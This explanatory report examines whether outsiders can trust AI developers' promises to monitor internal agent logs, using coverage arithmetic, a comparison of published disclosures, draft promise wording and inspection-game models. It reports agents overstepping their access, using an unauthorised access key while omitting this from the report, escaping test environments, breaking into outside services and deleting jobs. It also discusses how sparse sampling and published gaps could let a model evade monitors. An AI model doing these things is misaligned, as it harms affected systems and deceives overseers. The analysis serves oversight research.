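# Can outsiders trust an AI developer's promise to monitor its own models' logs?

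## What developers monitor, and what outsiders cannot see

Log monitoring means that an AI developer records what its models do inside the company and reviews those records for misconduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they do this, and all three published accounts of their systems between July and October 2026, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Almost nobody outside these companies can read the records or observe the reviews, so anyone who relies on a developer's promise to monitor is taking the company's word. The question is whether a developer can give outsiders better grounds for trust.

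This section concerns internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Employees have models write code, run experiments, generate training data and help with safety research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, single out the "privileged" tasks among these, which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure. Even without a public release, a model that does such work while pursuing goals its developer never intended could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has warned that internal systems could become serious threats long before regulators or the public know of them.

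Testing a model before employees get it catches some failures, but not all. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment it might meet, so the company also observes its models in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the earlier tests had not caught.

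A former OpenAI employee made an early public call for this sort of review in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. Drawing on the companies' public materials, the essay raised the concern that internal use went largely unmonitored, and advised readers to assume this of any company that did not specifically say otherwise. It compared AI developers to biology labs, which have to contain a pathogen while they study it, rather than to a carmaker test-driving a prototype on its own campus. As a minimum, it asked companies to log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs for problems such as scheming (a model covertly working against its developer), and investigate anything suspicious. Beyond that, it called for systems that could intervene while a model was still working.

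By their own account, the companies have since moved a long way towards that minimum. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside developers. So the old advice to assume that nobody is looking no longer fits what the companies say in public, though this doesn't establish whether their statements are true.

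### One transcript, from recording to response

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an unreleased coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) to find out why a nightly data job has slowed down. Partway through forty minutes of work, the agent reaches a storage folder that its account has no permission to open. It finds a colleague's access key in an old configuration file, uses the key to read the folder, and fixes the job. It then reports that the job now finishes in twelve minutes, but does not mention the key.

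First, the software that runs the agent logs the engineer's request, the company's standing instructions, the contents of every file the agent opened, and every tool call, meaning each command the agent issued and its result. It also logs the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. The part of the log that covers these forty minutes is the transcript.

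In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank that logs every model call and reasoning step, and judge that storing and processing it all would be impractically expensive. They advise such businesses to log less and concentrate on the risky uses. Although this advice is for customers, it is hard to reconcile with the call for developers to log everything. Developers still have a reason to store transcripts they don't read, because they can go back to them later only if they kept them.

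Next the developer chooses which transcripts to review. It may choose all of them, a random sample, or everything from the settings it considers dangerous. Developers commonly run a light check on all the traffic and reserve the more intensive analysis for whatever that check flags. Suppose the forty-minute session is selected.

The logs are usually read next by a monitor, a program that flags suspicious transcripts for people to examine. Most monitors are themselves AI models because there is too much for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated, gave much of the reading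 to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Like anyone who relies on AI to read transcripts, the investigators were left unsure whether its account of the agents was accurate.

In the invented case, the monitor correctly flags the transcript. It returns a high suspicion score and a short explanation that the agent used a credential nobody had given it. A flagged transcript does not always reach a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which describes this general sequence, points out that later filters can discard it.

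If the flag survives, a member of staff reads the transcript and judges whether the agent misused the key. The whole team may share that key, and the agent may have done only what a new colleague would have done, or the key may belong to one person and open far more than one folder. The reviewer needs some knowledge of the company's systems to tell which, and may have a long queue of false alarms to clear the same afternoon.

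Finally, the company responds. It might cancel the key, narrow the agent's permissions, search older transcripts for the same behaviour or suspend the model. After the failures with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from them, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and only then restored limited use. In the invented case, the agent had read the folder long before anyone responded. This kind of monitoring is "offline" because it examines actions after the model has taken them. It can limit the damage and prevent a repeat, but it cannot stop the first occurrence.

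### What the log leaves out

A language model produces each word by a long numerical computation, and even a complete log records the words but not the computation. The hidden state is whatever goes on inside the model that its log does not show.

In the access key case, the transcript shows that the agent used the key, but not why. One model might do so because training left it with a loose idea of which credentials it may use. Another might have a settled tendency to get past obstacles and leave that out of its reports. The two could produce identical transcripts, but a developer would want to treat them very differently. A clearer instruction might be enough for the first, while the second should probably not be running at all.

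The chain of thought narrows the gap when the model writes its reason down. But the model produces that text too, and it may be an incomplete or misleading account of the computation behind it. Some developers also measure the model's internal activity directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists "activation probes", small classifiers that check for worrying patterns in that activity, as the first layer of its system. These probes give a rough indication at best. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the internal traffic of OpenAI's coding agent skips that layer and goes straight to a model that reads the text.

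### Two different checks

So far only the developer has done any checking, and how well it checks the model depends on three quantities. The misconduct rate, q, is the probability that a given transcript contains misconduct by the model. The review rate, p, is the probability that the developer reviews a given transcript. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the developer notices misconduct when it reviews a transcript that contains some.

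A developer can set p more or less at will by paying for more reading. It can improve d, the detection rate, with better monitors and better-trained staff, but it has to measure d by experiment. The detection rate covers the whole review, so if the monitor flags the access key but a later filter drops the flag, that counts as a miss. Nobody observes q directly, because people can count only the misconduct they find.

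Coverage is closely tied to p. It is the share of all relevant model activity, including activity that was never logged, that a monitor or a person actually reviews. A developer could therefore review every transcript it holds and still have poor coverage. monika_j and Hobbhahn likewise distinguish the claim that monitors run in every internal setting from the claim that they would detect an agent operating beyond its developer's control. Evidence for either claim does not support the other.

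Outsiders want to know whether the developer keeps its promise to monitor. The developer has the transcripts, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its own description of what it does with them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that independent testers have usually worked through an external interface, sending a model questions and tasks before its release. Such testing can reveal a good deal about the model but almost nothing about whether anyone at the company reads the transcripts.

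Some of developers' reasons for keeping this material private are legitimate. Logs can expose unreleased research and how a company works, and a detailed description of a monitor can help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. But withholding the material limits what outsiders can check, whatever the motive. GovAI looked at what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about offline monitoring and concluded that external parties could not assess how effective the monitoring was overall. At the time, it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

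The exposure chance, r, is the probability per period that outsiders learn of a lapse if there is one. They might learn of it from an employee. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, an opinion piece, predicts that the public will keep depending on whistleblowers as long as meaningful oversight is missing. Invited reviewers might also find something, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, although The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got only a broad summary.

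The damage might also surface somewhere else. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers uncovered only months later. But discovering an attack doesn't establish that monitoring lapsed, because the developer may have monitored exactly as it promised and missed the attack. A developer may also skip its reviews for a year without anything going wrong. A count of publicly known incidents is therefore a poor guide to r.

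In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues take a more relaxed view. They accept that outsiders can hardly verify a developer's report without access, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and they argue that these form a written record regulators can hold a company to if its claims later prove false. This is a fair point, but it depends on somebody discovering that the claims were false, so the argument is weaker when r is low.

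### Three ways to get "no serious alerts"

Suppose the invented developer runs 100,000 transcripts in a quarter and publishes one sentence saying that monitoring produced no serious alerts. At least three situations fit that sentence.

The model may have behaved. There was no misconduct, and so there was nothing to find.

A developer may also find nothing because nobody read the relevant transcripts. If twenty transcripts contained something as bad as the access key, and the developer reviewed one transcript in a thousand at random, even reviewers who never missed a problem would have about a 98% chance of seeing none of the twenty. In a similar real case, Anthropic reviewed part of its internal traffic only by light sampling, and the incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations fell in that part, according to Diario TI.

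The monitor may also have missed the misconduct. Suppose the developer reviewed all 100,000 transcripts, including the twenty with misconduct, but each review had only a 1% chance of catching this kind of misconduct. If the misses are independent, the monitor would miss all twenty cases about 82% of the time.

The sentence barely helps a reader tell these situations apart. Someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should, after reading it, put them at roughly 36%, 35% and 29%. These numbers are made up, and the silence would be much stronger evidence if p and d were both higher, but the sentence omits both values.

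The list of alerts may be empty because nobody reviewed the transcripts, because the model behaved well, or because the monitor missed bad behavior. The developer can rule out the first explanation by checking its records of which transcripts it reviewed, but it cannot easily tell the other two apart. Outsiders cannot distinguish any of the three, and they also have to worry that the developer may know nobody looked and not say so.

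### Who the outsiders are

Regulators have the most formal interest in whether developers' monitoring can be trusted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. If regulators could trust the monitoring behind a summary, they could treat the summary as evidence and send inspectors to the companies whose promises looked weaker. Without that trust, they have to either file the summary without relying on it or demand access to everything.

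For customers, this is closer to a purchasing decision. Srikumar and Nguyen write that banks and hospitals are putting agents into critical work without mature monitoring of their own. A bank would have some reason to give an agent wider permissions or run lighter checks if it could believe that the developer had closely monitored the same model internally for weeks and followed up on what it found. Otherwise, the bank should pay for heavier monitoring or keep the agent away from client accounts, though many customers will probably take the risk.

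Rival developers are an unusual audience for this promise because they are also making it. Reviewing logs takes computing power and staff time, and acting on a bad finding can mean suspending a valuable model. A company could do both without fear of falling behind if it trusted its competitors to do the same. According to Charnock and colleagues, disclosure will make some developers want to look "best in class", while others will point to a laxer competitor to argue that their own practice is good enough. A competitor's claim gives developers little reason to do more if nobody believes it.

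Outsiders also include the general public, even people who have never used the product. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is meant to inform the public as well as researchers, AI developers and policymakers, but the framework is voluntary. Hugging Face and RubyGems were both affected by another company's internal agents. If people who run such services could trust the developer to notice a stray agent and disclose it promptly, they could plan on getting a warning. Otherwise, it is sensible for them to assume that no warning will come and to pay for defences accordingly. Voters face a similar but less direct choice when they decide how much of this to leave to the companies and how much to write into law.

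## Wording the promise so that it can be proved false

A developer that announces "we monitor our models for misconduct" has promised very little. If the invented developer read only twelve of its 100,000 transcripts in a quarter, the announcement would still be true. An employee who leaked this would embarrass the company but would not show that it had broken its promise, because the company never said how many transcripts it would read.

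The promise has to state in advance what would break it. For log monitoring, the developer has to specify which activity the promise covers, what share of that activity it will review and how soon, what the detection rate is and what test supports it, who will respond and how fast, what the exceptions are, and how outsiders will find out if the developer fails to do the monitoring it promised. If it leaves any of these out, it can keep the promise as worded while doing much less than readers expect.

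### What the percentage is a percentage of

The hypothetical developer might promise to review 99% of transcripts, but count only sessions in its standard coding tool. If an engineer ran the same model from a script on a laptop, that session would not be counted. If half the company's work moved to such scripts, real coverage would fall by half, but the published figure would stay at 99%.

Anthropic already faces questions about a number of this kind. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter what time period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic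 Risk Report*, takes the number to mean runs in which the model had unintended open access to the internet. If thezvi is right, there was one incident for roughly every 47,000 runs with that access. If 141,006 is only the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, and, say, a thousand of them could reach the internet, there was one for roughly every 330 runs with access.

The share reviewed can mislead even when everyone agrees on the total. Developers review different kinds of work at different rates, so coverage is a weighted average:

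coverage = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Coverage is the average review rate across all categories of model activity, weighted by each category's share of the total. Activity that nobody logs counts as a category with a review rate of zero. If a developer reads every coding session and one in 500 of everything else, coverage is just over 90% when coding makes up 90% of activity, but only about 10% when coding makes up 10%. Outsiders therefore need the volumes as well as the rates. The average alone isn't enough, because even with 90% coverage, the company may run its riskiest experiments in the mostly unread 10%.

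The developer also has to say whether its monitoring rate counts calls to the model or whole sessions. Suppose it samples 0.2% of calls, and a long session contains 500 calls. The chance that a monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company could then claim to monitor most long sessions, even though it would typically have read only one harmless call out of the 500.

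### Delay, detection and response

A promise to review every transcript, with no deadline, allows a backlog of any length. Even a promise with a deadline can allow long delays if the clock starts late. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. That would be quick for the forty-minute session with the access key. But if an agent works for three days, something it does on the first day could go unreviewed until the third, so a developer with long-running agents should measure the deadline from each action.

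How much delay is acceptable depends on the harm. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which allows delayed review for low-risk actions that staff can reverse. They want the system to block an action like a major cyberattack before it happens.

A developer could run every transcript through a program that never flags anything and truthfully report full coverage, so it also has to publish the detection rate and the test that produced it. A common method is the seeded test, in which someone places known examples of misconduct among real transcripts and counts how many the monitoring finds. A perfect score on ten examples is weak evidence, because a monitor that misses 26% of cases would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. By the same standard, a perfect score on 300 examples would put the miss rate at no more than about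 1%.

The developer must also say exactly what it tested, because one component can test well even if the full system is weak. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, included a passage on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard). Three days later, the company amended the passage to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

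The promise should set a separate deadline for a person to act on an alert. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A company that promises only to flag breaches quickly could leave an alert unreviewed all weekend without breaking its promise.

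It also matters who reviews the alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of human review in a related system, which checks training environments for flaws that reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This failure would not have broken a promise that "a human reviews every alert." The promise would be more useful if the developer named a role with the authority to suspend the model, and published how often reviewers dismiss alerts and how often a second reader disagrees.

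### Exceptions and lapses

Every developer will have some activity that it doesn't monitor. If the promise allows for this with an exception that has no stated limit, such as "where practicable", the developer can leave any amount of activity unmonitored and still claim to have kept the promise.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, describes one such gap at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

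Publishing exceptions in detail could help a misaligned model exploit them. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, and according to the commentary, it describes them only in an unredacted version of its report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Publishing review rates carries a similar risk, since a model that had learned which traffic goes unread could misbehave only there. A developer can reduce these risks by publishing the size of a gap and the kind of work it affects, while disclosing how to exploit it only to a regulator or an outside assessor. It can also promise a high minimum review rate for every category, which gives a misaligned model much less useful information than a table of uneven rates.

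The promise needs a deadline for reporting lapses, because otherwise a developer that has stopped monitoring can wait to disclose it until the timing is convenient. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' chats with its models without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this on 14 August 2026, about four months after the lapse ended. These classifiers filtered conversations and did not review agent logs, but a log monitor could fail in the same way. According to the article, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the chats it had kept and reported no evidence of concerning misuse.

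The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an expected interval of three to six months between reports. The August edition covers events up to 15 July, so Anthropic could keep to this schedule and still say nothing until February 2027 about a lapse that began on 16 July. It may well disclose it sooner, as it did with the July incidents, but the schedule does not require it to.

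A duty to report lapses does little by itself to help outsiders discover them. But it means that a developer that knowingly keeps quiet about a lapse has broken a second promise, and one leaked email could be enough to prove it.

### Three published accounts

OpenAI's figures from March 2026 look the strongest. Tarre reports that the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions with its internal coding agents over five months, with less than 0.1% of the traffic outside the monitoring system. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI designed for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

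The uncovered tenth of a percent of 20 million sessions is 20,000. These sessions came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where a developer might expect its standard safeguards to be weakest, so they are not a random sample. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teamers. If OpenAI had also published how many attempts the red-teamers made, readers could have calculated a detection rate for that kind of attempt.

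OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misconduct in open-ended real traffic. Instead, it pointed out that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. Employees can report only what they notice, so the first result is probably informative mainly about blatant cases. OpenAI noted that the test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects. The absence of top-severity alerts gives some reassurance about crude misconduct, but much less about a model that hides what it is doing.

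The denominator mattered more than any of this. OpenAI's March figures covered internal coding work, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment, which those figures apparently left out. The 99.9% could therefore have been exactly right and still irrelevant to the environment where the breach began.

OpenAI has since enlarged the system. Business Today reports that it now covers all evaluations, frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. In a replay of the July attack, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. Exactly what it covers is still a little unclear, because OpenAI has elsewhere claimed to monitor all internal deployments that use tools. An internal agent built without Codex would fit that description but perhaps not the newer one.

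People also see only some of what the enlarged system examines. Reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then examine the full transcript and assess whether a case needs human attention. The system alerts human responders when it finds evidence of a problem that could require intervention. OpenAI decides what counts as such evidence and could raise that threshold without contradicting this description.

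Anthropic's August report breaks its review rates down by type of traffic. According to the table in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, monitors read:

- all output with extended thinking (a written chain of thought) from common agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent;
- 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds;
- 5% of output with extended thinking that carries markers of tool use;
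- 0.2% of other internal traffic with such markers;
- 0.02% of everything else, and that inconsistently.

The monitor with the 100% rate reads the model's output but not the prompt. In the access key case, it would see the command that used the key but might not see whether the engineer had given permission. A second monitor reads both, and about half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches it at some point. After further filtering, researchers examine about 50 cases a week by hand. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

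According to the commentary, Anthropic's cyber incidents were in the category of traffic sampled at 0.2%, a rate too low to deter much. Anthropic's post of 31 August is consistent with this. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. It found the three July incidents through a retrospective search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

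Since then, Anthropic has extended its delayed monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use of its frontier models. It has also added a classifier to its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now runs in higher-risk training environments. The post gives no new percentages, and the claim to cover "most other forms" of use could be true even if Anthropic reviewed almost any share of the logs within each form.

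Anthropic's list of coverage rates, which ends in 0.02%, is a more useful disclosure than OpenAI's 99.9%, even though it looks worse. It shows outsiders where Anthropic was barely monitoring, and an inspector with access could test each rate separately. Its main omission is the volume of each category, which outsiders need to calculate overall coverage. If readers rank companies by their best number, developers will learn to publish only that one.

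Google DeepMind defines its measures most clearly but publishes the fewest results. Shah and Flynn name three measures: coverage, the fraction of traffic monitored; recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviours caught; and time-to-response. They write that the company constantly measures all three, but they publish no values. They report that a prototype monitor has analysed a million coding tasks, but not how many tasks there were in total, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. Recall is the same as the detection rate, which OpenAI could not confidently measure in real traffic, so Google DeepMind would have to explain whether its figure comes from planted examples or from something else. As the promise stands, a company could keep it while catching only 5% of misaligned behaviours, as long as it measured that rate.

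The table's OpenAI column is based on Tarre and Business Today, and its Anthropic column is based on Anthropic's own documents and the commentary. "No figure" means that these sources don't include one.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | March: standard internal coding deployments. October: frontier reinforcement learning runs, evaluations, internal Codex use | Internal traffic in five categories; since August, "most other forms" of internal agent use | Coding agent tasks, in a prototype |
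| Share reviewed | March: over 99.9%. October: "all" | 100%, 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02%, by category | No figure |
| Delay | March: within 30 minutes of a session's end | Real time for evaluations and higher-risk training; no figure for the rest | Delayed for reversible actions, real time for high-risk ones; no figure |
| Detection rate | All employee-reported cases flagged; miss rate in real traffic unknown | Red-teaming found several vulnerabilities; no figure | Defined as recall; no figure |
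| Response | Safety and security teams; three minutes in one incident | Researchers examine about 50 cases a week; no deadline | Human review; no figure |
| Exceptions | March: under 0.1%, mainly bespoke or local setups | Some employees and some use of sensitive clusters; size unknown | No figure |
| Reporting of lapses | No stated deadline | Risk reports every three to six months | No stated deadline |

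The row for detection is the most serious weakness, because a quarter with no reported incidents means little unless outsiders know how well the monitoring detects them. The row for lapses would be the easiest to fix, since a deadline requires nothing of a developer until it has a lapse to report. All seven items would fit naturally in the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 already requires.

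A company's lawyers may prefer the vague version because it sets no number that the company could be sued for missing. They could reasonably insist on low minimums at first. A promise to read 60% of evaluation transcripts would still give outsiders more to check than a promise of "robust monitoring" does.

The invented developer could adopt the wording below, in which the numbers are illustrative. It would attach a list of work categories and a scale that defines each alert level. The promise covers tests run by partners because Anthropic's July incidents took place in a third party's environment, which a promise about "internal use" might not have covered. It requires 300 planted examples because that is enough to estimate a detection rate near 90% to within three or four percentage points.

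> We will log every action our models take in internal work, including training and evaluation, and in tests that partners run for us. Monitors will read at least 99% of the actions in each listed category within an hour of their occurring. Every quarter, we will publish each category's volume and explain anything we left unread. An outside assessor will also plant 300 examples of misconduct each quarter, and if we catch fewer than 270, we have broken this promise. A duty officer with the power to suspend the model will examine every level-3 alert within 30 minutes. We will announce any lapse within 14 days of discovering it, even if it did no harm.

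## Setting the review rate: the one-round inspection game

The draft promise has monitors read at least 99% of actions. That much monitoring is expensive, and whoever pays for it might fairly ask why 40% wouldn't be enough, or 0.2%, the rate at which Anthropic sampled some of its traffic. An inspection game is one way to work out an answer. In such a game, one side decides whether to pay for a check and the other decides whether to break a rule. Researchers have used these games to study arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

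In this game, the developer inspects the model. The simplest version has one round and one transcript. The developer chooses whether to review the transcript and the model chooses whether to misbehave, each without knowing the other's choice. The game assumes that the model acts as if it weighed gains against losses. That assumption is doubtful for AI, but it is useful to work out its consequences before testing it.

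### Payoffs and equilibrium

The model gains g from undetected misconduct and loses f if the developer catches it. If the model behaves, it gets nothing, whether or not the developer reviews its logs. A review costs the developer c, whatever the result. Catching misconduct saves the developer v, the damage that the misconduct would otherwise have done.

Suppose that g = 1, f = 4, c = 1 and v = 100, and that a review notices misconduct half the time, so d = 0.5. These numbers are invented. The model's units need not match the developer's, because only the ratios within each side's payoffs matter. The average payoffs are then:

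| | Model behaves | Model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reviews** | Developer −1, model 0 | Developer −51, model −1.5 |
| **Developer doesn't review** | Developer 0, model 0 | Developer −100, model +1 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the developer always reviewed, the model would do better to behave. But if the model always behaved, reviews would find nothing, and the developer would do better to stop. The model would then do better to misbehave, and the developer would do better to resume reviewing.

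The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own, therefore has both sides acting at random. If the developer reviews with probability p, it catches misconduct with probability pd, so misconduct is worth this much to the model on average:

(1 − pd)g − pdf = g − pd(g + f)

The value is positive when p is low and negative when p is high. It reaches zero at:

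p* = g / (d(g + f))

With the numbers above, p* is 1/(0.5 × 5), or 0.4. Below that rate misconduct pays, and above it behaving pays.

On the developer's side, a review costs c and saves qdv on average, where q is the misconduct rate. The two are equal at:

q* = c / (dv)

This comes to 1/(0.5 × 100), or 0.02. In equilibrium, the developer reviews 40% of transcripts and the model misbehaves in 2% of them.

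Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so the formula for the review rate doesn't include the cost of reviewing, and the formula for the misconduct rate doesn't include the model's gain. This is because the developer randomises only if the model's misconduct rate leaves it indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing, and the model randomises only if the review rate leaves it indifferent between misbehaving and behaving.

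### What binding commitment adds

In equilibrium, the developer loses an average of 2 per transcript, of which 0.4 comes from reviewing and 1.6 from misconduct it misses. The hypothetical developer runs 100,000 transcripts in a quarter. The model would misbehave about 2,000 times, and the developer would miss about 1,600 of those cases.

Now suppose that the developer binds itself to a review rate of 41%, and that the model has this information before it acts. The model's expected gain from misconduct is now 1 − 0.41 × 0.5 × 5, or −0.025, so it always behaves. The developer suffers no damage, and its only loss is the 0.41 per transcript from reviewing.

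A binding promise to review cuts the developer's loss by about four-fifths, even though the developer reads almost exactly as much as before. The promise keeps the reviews going even when there is no misconduct. Without it, some misconduct has to continue, because only misconduct makes reviewing worthwhile.

This result comes from the literature on arms control. In Dresher's classical version of the game, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the inspections. Maschler showed in 1966 what the inspector gains by committing to its random schedule in advance, which is called inspector leadership. Von Stengel extends both results to repeated violations with different rewards. In his model, as in the single round, an inspector who commits uses the same inspection probabilities as one who cannot, but under commitment the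 other side obeys the rule as long as inspections remain.

That last condition matters to a developer with a fixed review budget. In Dresher's game with three months and one inspection, suppose a violation is worth 1 to the violator if it succeeds and −1 if it is caught. The inspector should come in the first, second and third months with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A violation in the first month is then worth 3/4 − 1/4, or 1/2. Waiting until the third month, and violating only if the inspector has already come, is also worth 1/2. If the inspector always came before the third month, waiting would be safe and worth 1. So a promise to review 40% of transcripts is better than a promise to review 40,000 a quarter, because the developer could use up the 40,000 reviews before the quarter ends. Stored logs also help, since a developer can go back to last month's transcripts, whereas Dresher's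 inspector can catch only a violation in progress.

The developer loses nothing by disclosing the review rate in this game. *Audit Games* (2013), whose running example is a hospital auditing an employee, also assumes that the other side learns the audit strategy, either by watching the auditor or by reading what the auditor publishes. An auditor that commits to a strategy in this way does better than in any equilibrium without commitment. The paper also compares a published audit strategy to a published cryptographic algorithm, which has to stay secure when everyone knows how it works.

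Once the model has stopped misbehaving, the developer has no incentive to keep reviewing, because each review costs it 1 and saves it 0. A developer that secretly stopped reviewing would save about 41,000 in the quarter, and its published results would look the same. Nothing in the one-round game prevents this, so commitment helps only if something outside the game makes the promise binding.

### Why harsher penalties disappoint

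Raising the penalty lowers the review rate but doesn't reduce misconduct. If f rises from 4 to 9, p* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but q* stays at 0.02. The harsher penalty makes each offence less attractive, but the developer responds by reviewing less, and the two effects cancel out. The developer's total loss also stays at 2. That loss always equals c/d, so without commitment, only cheaper or more accurate reviews can reduce it.

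If the developer can commit to a review rate, the same increase in the penalty lets it announce a rate just above 0.2 instead of 0.4 and still stop all misconduct, with about half as much reviewing. A developer that relies on penalties without committing to a rate should expect less reviewing and just as much misconduct.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two AI systems trained together: a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to check them. In equilibrium, the solver's penalty affects how often the auditor checks but not how often the solver misbehaves. The solver misbehaves less when the auditor gets a larger reward for catching misconduct, and more when checks or false alarms reduce the auditor's reward by a larger amount.

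They also give a reason not to read q* as a forecast. AI systems adjust gradually through training, and that adjustment does not generally lead to the mixed equilibrium. To address this, they propose changing the rewards throughout training. In experiments with a small coding model, this cut hallucinated answers by as much as 52%. The result is evidence for adaptive rewards in training, but we can infer little from it about monitoring inside a company.

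A given penalty also cannot deter misconduct if reviews catch too little of it, however often the developer reviews. Since p cannot exceed 1, the developer can deter misconduct only if d is at least g/(g + f), which is 1/5 in the running example. If reviews caught only a tenth of misconduct, the model would still gain 0.5 on average by misbehaving, even if the developer read every transcript. The model would therefore keep misbehaving, and the developer would keep reviewing because each catch saves so much.

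Low review rates run into the same arithmetic. The penalty has to exceed the gain by a factor of 1/(pd) − 1, which gives the following thresholds for the five review rates in Anthropic's August report:

| Review rate | Penalty needed if reviews catch everything | Penalty needed if reviews catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | any | 1 × gain |
| 25% | 3 × gain | 7 × gain |
| 5% | 19 × gain | 39 × gain |
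| 0.2% | 499 × gain | 999 × gain |
| 0.02% | 4,999 × gain | 9,999 × gain |

A penalty of 499 times the gain is plausible in some cases. A model that gained a little from each shortcut might lose hundreds of later chances if discovery meant permanent withdrawal. The table also overstates the penalty needed to deter long offences, because Anthropic samples pieces of traffic rather than whole transcripts. Misconduct that showed in fifty separately sampled calls would have about a 9.5% chance of appearing in at least one reviewed call. If the reviewer could recognise it from a single call, a penalty of about 9.5 times the gain would be enough.

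Large gains are harder to deter because the developer can take away only what the model already has, which caps the penalty f. If the gain rose to 36 and f stayed at 4, the developer would have to catch 90% of attempts. Random review is therefore much better at deterring petty shortcuts than at deterring a rare attempt to escape the developer's control.

Raising p without checking its effect on d is also risky. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study regulators and firms rather than developers and models. They find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, particularly when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose that the hypothetical developer's monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts and its staff can examine 400 flags a quarter. A 40% review rate produces 400 flags, and the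 staff can examine them all. A 100% rate produces 1,000, of which they can still examine only 400, so d falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the chance of catching misconduct stays at 20%.

### Publishing the rate, hiding the draw

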